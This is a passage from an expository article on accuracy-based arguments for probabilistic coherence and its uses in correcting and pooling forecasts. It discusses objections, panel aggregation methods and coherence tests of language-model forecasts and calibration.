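Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry, that a person's evidence may rule out the change that would improve their accuracy. Suppose someone forecasts 0.95 for heavy rain (E) and 0.55 for rain (F), and knows that heavy rain has an objective chance of 0.95. A coherent forecast must give F at least as high a number as E. If neither happens, the original forecast's Brier penalty is 1.205, so the squares of the two numbers in any forecast that dominates it must sum to less than 1.205. Every coherent forecast that dominates the original must therefore give E a number below 0.78, which contradicts what this person knows about the chance of heavy rain.

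One reply is to apply the accuracy argument only to initial credences, those a person holds before getting any evidence. Since no evidence yet rules out the dominating forecasts, initial credences should be coherent, and conditionalization then keeps them coherent as evidence arrives. This explains why a person who reasoned well throughout will be coherent now, but it is less useful to someone who is already incoherent and wants to know what to change.

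Pettigrew's principle about chances deals with the example more directly. If E has a chance of 0.95, then F has a chance between 0.95 and 1. For any such chance, the forecast (0.95, 0.95) has a lower expected Brier penalty than (0.95, 0.55), by at least 0.16. The new forecast is coherent and respects the evidence. However, the improvement is no longer certain. If neither event happens, the new forecast has a penalty of 1.805, against 1.205 for the original. The reply also requires people to know something about the chances, and often they do not.

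### Beliefs that change the facts

Dominance reasoning compares two forecasts case by case and assumes that switching forecasts does not change which case occurs. Michael Caie showed in 2013 how this assumption can fail. Let P be the proposition that a certain person's credence in P is below one half. Suppose the person gives P a credence of 0.5 and its negation a credence of 1. Then P is false, and the Brier penalty is 0.25.

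These credences are incoherent, and (0.25, 0.75) dominates them. Its penalty is 0.125 if P is false and 1.125 if P is true, compared with 0.25 and 1.25 for the original. But anyone who adopts it has a credence in P below one half, which makes P true, so their penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.125. No coherent credences give a penalty below 0.5.

In an example by Greaves, also from 2013, a person can see one child in a garden. Ten others are indoors, and the chance that each will come out falls from 1 to one half as the person's credence in the visible child rises from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain that the visible child is not there incurs a penalty of 1 but can be certain, and right, about the other ten. Someone who is certain that the child is there incurs no penalty for that belief, but each of the other ten is as likely to come out as not, so the expected penalty is 2.5. If the only aim is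 to have accurate beliefs, the person should deny that the visible child is there.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should judge credences by how well they fit the world, not by what would happen if someone adopted them. On that view, the facts about the ten children stay fixed while we compare credences, so denying that the visible child is there only makes the person less accurate. The reply is less convincing for Caie's example, where the fact is about the credence itself and cannot stay fixed when the credence changes. The accuracy argument is therefore safest for beliefs that don't affect their own truth.

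### Penalties and bets

In both Dutch book arguments and the accuracy argument, incoherent agents lose something in every case. An agent could avoid the Dutch book loss by refusing to bet, but the accuracy argument involves no bets or opponent.

However, the argument applies only to an agent that cares about the penalty. Suppose an agent uses its forecasts only to decide whether to prepare for each event, and prepares whenever the probability exceeds one half. It will make the same decisions with (0.95, 0.55) as with the coherent forecast (0.95, 0.96), so correcting the forecast gains it nothing. A strictly proper rule gives some weight to every range of thresholds, so it suits an agent that may face many different decisions. Pettigrew notes that adding up the penalties is natural if they are losses of something whose value to the agent is proportional to its amount. Dutch book arguments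 usually treat money this way.

The theorem does not require the agent to pursue any goal or to have a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. Even a printed table of probabilities can be coherent. An agent with coherent beliefs can have harmful aims, and accurate beliefs may help it achieve them.

The theorem also does not show that training will make an agent coherent. If a system is trained to minimise a strictly proper score, correcting an incoherent forecast would reduce its loss whatever the outcomes. But training may not produce the correction, especially if related questions rarely appear together or if the correction makes the system worse at something else training rewards.

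These limits bear on a debate about *coherence arguments* on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents who do not act as if they had consistent probabilities and utilities follow strategies that are worse by their own standards. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so such arguments do not show that an agent will pursue goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later said that the theorems usually cited do not establish Yudkowsky's claim about utilities. The 2009 theorem does not settle this dispute about preferences.

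The theorem gives a clear result about belief, because Shah's point does not apply to a forecast for a fixed list of events. No account of an agent's goals can make the forecast (0.95, 0.55) coherent. But the result depends on knowing what the numbers refer to. If a system does not state its probabilities, researchers have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and they may be able to explain an apparent inconsistency by interpreting those beliefs differently.

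### Coherence as a test for AI systems

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using coherence to evaluate AI systems without knowing the right answers. A tester divides the possibilities into basic cases and builds events from them, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York. The system then states a probability for each event. Because the tester built the events, the tester knows how they are logically related.

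The test score is the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per dollar staked. It is zero exactly when the forecast is coherent, and it can be calculated with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. For (0.95, 0.55), the opponent does best by staking equal amounts against E and on F, which guarantees a profit of 20 cents per dollar. The tester could instead use the guaranteed reduction in the Brier penalty, which is 0.08 for this forecast and is also zero only for coherent forecasts.

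No further test of the same answers could reveal incoherence in a system that passes. Andrews suggests giving the system a fixed role for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree. But the system fails if it changes its answer when a tester rewords a question. Developers could also use the score as a penalty during training.

Andrews stresses that passing a coherence test is not enough, because a system's probabilities and utilities "could be terrible" even if they are consistent. For example, a system could pass while giving snow in Boston a probability of 0.99 on every day in July, if its other answers matched. Testers need outcomes to detect that error, so Andrews presents coherence tests as a complement to proper scoring rules. The theorem connects the two by showing that a system that fails the coherence test is certain to incur a larger penalty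 under a proper scoring rule than it needs to, though the size of the penalty depends on the outcomes.

### When the logic is unknown

Andrews can assume that the tester knows how the events are related. The theorem likewise assumes that the possible truth patterns are known, but a limited reasoner may not know them. Suppose someone doesn't realise that E implies F, and so thinks E might happen without F. Including this fourth case makes (0.95, 0.55) coherent. The replacement (0.75, 0.75) no longer dominates it, because its Brier penalty in the extra case is 0.625, against 0.305 for the original.

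The difficulty is more severe for mathematical questions. Whether a particular 400-digit number is prime has only one possible answer, so the only coherent credence that it is prime is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. Someone who has not worked out the answer and gives 0.5 is incoherent. The theorem correctly implies that a better credence exists, but finding it requires working out whether the number is prime.

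Andrews cites related work from 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on credences in logical statements. Their criterion requires that no trading strategy a computer could carry out can make unlimited profits by betting against the reasoner's credences over time. The reasoner does not have to know every logical consequence at once, so it can be uncertain about a calculation it has not yet completed. However, the criterion brings back the bets and the opponent that the 2009 theorem does not need.

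## Correcting and pooling the forecasts of people and language models

Anyone who knows how the events in a forecast are logically related can replace an incoherent forecast with its projection before learning any outcomes. The probabilities need not come from one person, so the same method can combine a panel's estimates.

### One list for a whole panel

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, considered judges who assess different but overlapping sets of events. Their *coherent approximation principle* puts every judge's estimates into one list and replaces it with the nearest coherent list, measured by squared distance. If two judges assess the same event, it appears twice, and coherence requires the two entries to be equal.

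Suppose one judge gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. Their combined list is (0.6, 0.9), and because both entries are about the same event, the only possible truth patterns are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The nearest coherent list is (0.75, 0.75), so the panel's forecast is the mean of the two. If it rains, the judges' Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the panel's is 0.0625. If it stays dry, the judges' penalties average 0.585 and the panel's is 0.5625. The panel's penalty is 0.0225 below the judges' average either way, so the guaranteed gain over the two entries together is 0.045. The panel does not always beat the better judge, because if it rains, the judge who said 0.9 has the lowest penalty.

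The guarantee also covers only the total penalty, so the penalty for an individual event may rise. In the earlier example, the projection changes the forecasts from 0.95 for heavy rain and 0.55 for rain to 0.75 for both. If both events happen, the penalty for rain falls from 0.2025 to 0.0625, but the penalty for heavy rain rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625.

As with the heavy-rain forecast, the guarantee can fail if the projection does not match the scoring rule. The log projection of the two judges' estimates gives rain a probability of about 0.786. If it stays dry, the forecast's Brier penalty is 0.618, higher than the judges' average of 0.585.

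A similar match matters between the methods used to repair and pool forecasts in separate steps. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that, for an event and its opposite, the order of the steps makes no difference if the two methods match. Ordinary averaging matches repair by squared distance, and geometric averaging matches repair by a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a Bregman divergence built from logarithms. For heavy rain and rain, however, the order can matter even with ordinary averaging and squared distance. Suppose one forecast gives these events probabilities of (0.95, 0.55) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Pooling them first gives (0.525, 0.725), which needs no repair. Repairing the first forecast to (0.75, 0.75) before pooling gives (0.425, 0.825). The coherent approximation principle gives the same answer as pooling first.

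### Making the projection computable

Simple averaging of coherent forecasts can give an incoherent result if some judges skip questions. In an example from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, one judge gives event A a probability of 0.75 and event B 0.2. Another gives A 0.6 and "A and B" 0.4, and a third gives both B and "A and B" 0. The averages are 0.1 for B and 0.2 for "A and B", but "A and B" can't be more probable than B. The coherent approximation principle changes both to 0.15 and leaves A at its average of 0.675.

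Finding the projection for a large panel is much harder. With 30 basic events there can be 2³⁰ possible cases, over a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, because even checking a forecast for coherence includes deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Nobody knows a method for doing that whose running time grows only as a power of the formula's length. Osherson and Vardi approximated the projection with simulated annealing, a form of random search, but the search took many hours on panels of reasonable size.

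Predd and colleagues found a faster method that relies on people usually judging simple combinations of events. They divide the list into small overlapping groups, such as A, B and "A and B". They project the numbers in one group onto that group's coherent set, leave the other numbers unchanged, and move to the next group, cycling through the groups repeatedly. Every truth pattern is coherent within each group, so no step moves the forecast further from any truth pattern. The total Brier penalty therefore never rises, whichever events occur, so a user can stop after any number of cycles.

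The result may still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.5, and each pair has probability 0 of happening together. The forecasts for any two events and their conjunction are coherent, but the full set is not, because the probabilities of three mutually exclusive events cannot add up to 1.5.

### How much people's forecasts improve

Predd and colleagues tested their algorithm on five existing data sets. Business students forecast stock prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball enthusiasts forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local housing and pollution. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of which combined two basic events using "and", "or" and "not". On the stock data, the algorithm took about 10 seconds to process 1,598 estimates.

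The table gives the average Brier penalty per event for the original estimates and for three ways of changing them.

| Subject (number of people) | Original | Each person repaired | Simple average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (47) | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy (31) | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 (29) | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
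| Basketball, game 2 (36) | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution (17) | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The mathematics guarantees that each method improves on the original estimates, and that pooling and repairing improves on simple averaging. In the data, pooling and repairing cut the original penalty by 16% to 31%. Some of the forecasts were still poor. Giving every event a probability of 0.5 always yields a penalty of 0.25. The original stock and housing forecasts did worse than that, and the pooled stock forecasts did barely better.

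A second measure offers a more independent test because the theorem does not cover it. This measure is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Repairing each person's estimates raised this difference in all five data sets, for example from 0.129 to 0.210 for housing and pollution. Pooling the judges' estimates as well gave a smaller difference than individual repair alone in four of the five, and for the economic forecasts it gave no improvement over the original estimates.

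In 2008 the same group published *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, which presents the approach as a way to generalise averaging to panels whose members choose what to assess. In experiments with real forecasts, the approach was competitive with other methods in accuracy.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

Making a panel's estimates coherent does not require deciding which judges to trust. *Coherence weighting* also gives more influence to judges whose original estimates needed less correction. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, credit the 2008 work with showing that this weighting improves group forecasts about sports and the economy.

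One formula gives a judge the weight exp(−βι), where ι is the distance between the judge's original and repaired forecasts and β sets how sharply the weight falls as that distance grows. For the forecasts (0.95, 0.55), ι is about 0.283. If β is 10, this judge gets about 6% of the weight of a fully coherent one.

The largest test used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 judges about the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting judges by two measures of credibility significantly improved accuracy over the unweighted method, with a similar running time. A conference paper, *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* (2011), reports that adding fixed constraints and correcting for psychological bias also improved on the unweighted method with the same data.

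The theorem doesn't guarantee that giving coherent judges more weight improves a pooled forecast, because a coherent judge can be badly wrong. Suppose one judge gives an event 0.1 and its opposite 0.9, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3. Correcting the second forecast to make it coherent gives 0.8 and 0.2, and an equal average then gives the event 0.45. Using only the first judge's forecast gives the event 0.1, which is much worse if the event happens. Whether weighting helps therefore depends on whether coherent people tend to know more.

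Collins and colleagues tested this on two earlier data sets. They repaired all the estimates first, so any further gain came from the weights. In the first data set, 58 psychology students judged related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The researchers simulated groups of up to 100 judges by drawing repeatedly from these students. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4% compared with equal weights.

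Weighting by coherence helped more when the students saw related statements far apart. People who know the answer give coherent numbers without trying. People who are guessing can make their numbers add up if the statements appear together, but they may not remember their earlier guesses if the statements are far apart. Coherence on other topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy, and weighting by it gave almost no reliable improvement when related statements appeared together.

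The 21.4% figure should be treated with some caution because it is based on absolute error, which is not a proper score and rewards exaggerated answers. Collins and colleagues found that strong weighting often favoured judges who were both coherent and certain. The finding is more credible because the original analysis of these data, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, also found that weighting helped, using the Brier score, which is proper.

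In the second data set, 2,858 people received some probabilities about two fictional turtle species and had to work out others. Weighting the answers by coherence cut the absolute error by up to 38.0%. Each correct answer was itself a probability, determined by Bayes' theorem, so exaggerating did not help. But the task also favoured coherence weighting, because the same reasoning makes these answers both coherent and correct.

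Even so, the heaviest weights sometimes made large groups less accurate. Four participants had answered 0.5 to every question, which happened to be coherent, and the method gave them great influence. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them.

### Language models

Researchers can measure how incoherent a language model's forecasts are by how much replacement forecasts are certain to improve the score. Daniel Paleka and colleagues did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), testing selected logical relations between a model's forecasts.

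Switching from a forecast f to its projection g guarantees an improvement of at least D(g, f), and no other forecast h can guarantee more. The projection g is a weighted average of truth patterns. Under the same weights, the average improvement from switching from f to h is D(g, f) − D(g, h), so in at least one case h gains no more than D(g, f).

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead used the betting measure that Andrews had proposed for testing AI systems. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. Three cut-offs divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models answered each question in a separate session.

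In one example, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave their union 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. An opponent who bets a third of a unit on each range and a third against the union makes a sure profit of about 0.011. The Brier projection changes each number by about 0.011, giving 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. This is guaranteed to lower the Brier score by the sum of the three squared changes, which is only about 0.0004.

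Average guaranteed profits ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Some models had training data from after the forecast dates, which may have affected their accuracy scores.

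The narrow range of Brier scores is unsurprising because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only how often they fall in each range would expect a score of about 0.205. Squaring also makes small inconsistencies hard to detect in the Brier score. If the guaranteed profit on the 14 questions is m, the guaranteed Brier gain per question is between m²/14 and m². For a profit of 0.199, this is between about 0.003 and 0.040, but for a profit of 0.002 it is at most 0.000004.

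How the researchers asked the questions greatly affected incoherence. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, asking all 14 questions at once nearly eliminated it. Averaging five repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical each time. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased incoherence, and the worst raised it about tenfold.

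Asking all the questions at once makes the answers easier to use together, but it may make coherence a poorer sign of knowledge. The students' coherence was less informative when they saw related statements together. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether this is also true of language models.

### Coherence and calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this normally requires knowing the outcomes. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) asks what one can learn about calibration from only the forecaster's answers and the logical relations between them.

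Coherence does not guarantee calibration, as the earlier example of forecasting snow in Boston in July shows. A forecaster can also be calibrated on every question and still be incoherent every time. In Kato's example, an event happens half the time. The forecaster gives it a probability of 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, but always gives its opposite 0.5. The forecasts for each question match the frequencies, but the two probabilities add up to either 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. The Brier projection replaces (1, 0.5) with (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) with (0.25, 0.75). This halves the total penalty, from 0.25 to 0.125, but the new forecasts are not calibrated, because the event always happens when it gets 0.75 and never happens when it gets 0.25.

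A forecaster whose probabilities are still incoherent after averaging over many cases is not calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's average probability for each event equals that event's frequency, and frequencies are always coherent. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that answers classification questions with probabilities. When the auditors asked separately about three mutually exclusive labels, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The labels' frequencies cannot add up to more than 1, so Jev's answers to at least one of the three questions were not calibrated.

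Individual answers can conflict even when their averages are coherent. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to give an event and its opposite the probabilities (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) or (1, 0.25). Both averages are 0.5, which is coherent. But the opposite gets 0.75 only when the event gets 0. If the zeros are calibrated, the event never happens in those cases, so the opposite always happens and 0.75 is too low. At least one of the two sets of answers must therefore be miscalibrated. Kato proves that the calibration error, averaged over the two questions, is at least 1/16 whatever the outcomes.

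Kato also tested four predictors on two data sets in a preregistered study. For seven of the eight combinations, the method established lower bounds of 0.029 to 0.194 on the average calibration error. The eighth did not pass the pilot stage. These bounds depend on describing the logical relations correctly, since a wrong relation can make a calibrated predictor look miscalibrated.

### Consistency across prompts

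Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, apply the same geometry to a different kind of consistency. They call a language model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as two wordings of one question. They project the original model onto the set of coherent models, using a Bregman divergence averaged over prompts.

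If the ideal model is in that set, projection brings the original model closer to it by at least the divergence between the projected and original models. This is the inequality behind the 2009 theorem, with the ideal model in place of a truth pattern. For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another, equally common wording. Projection under squared distance gives 0.7 for both. If the ideal probability is 1, the average squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

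The condition on the ideal model matters more here than in the original theorem. A truth pattern always belongs to the coherent set if the logic is right, but two prompts that look equivalent may call for different answers. If the ideal probabilities in the example were 0.9 and 0.5, the original model would be perfect, and the projection would introduce an error of 0.2 under each wording. Mohri and colleagues also derive guarantees for ideal models that lie close to the coherent set but outside it.
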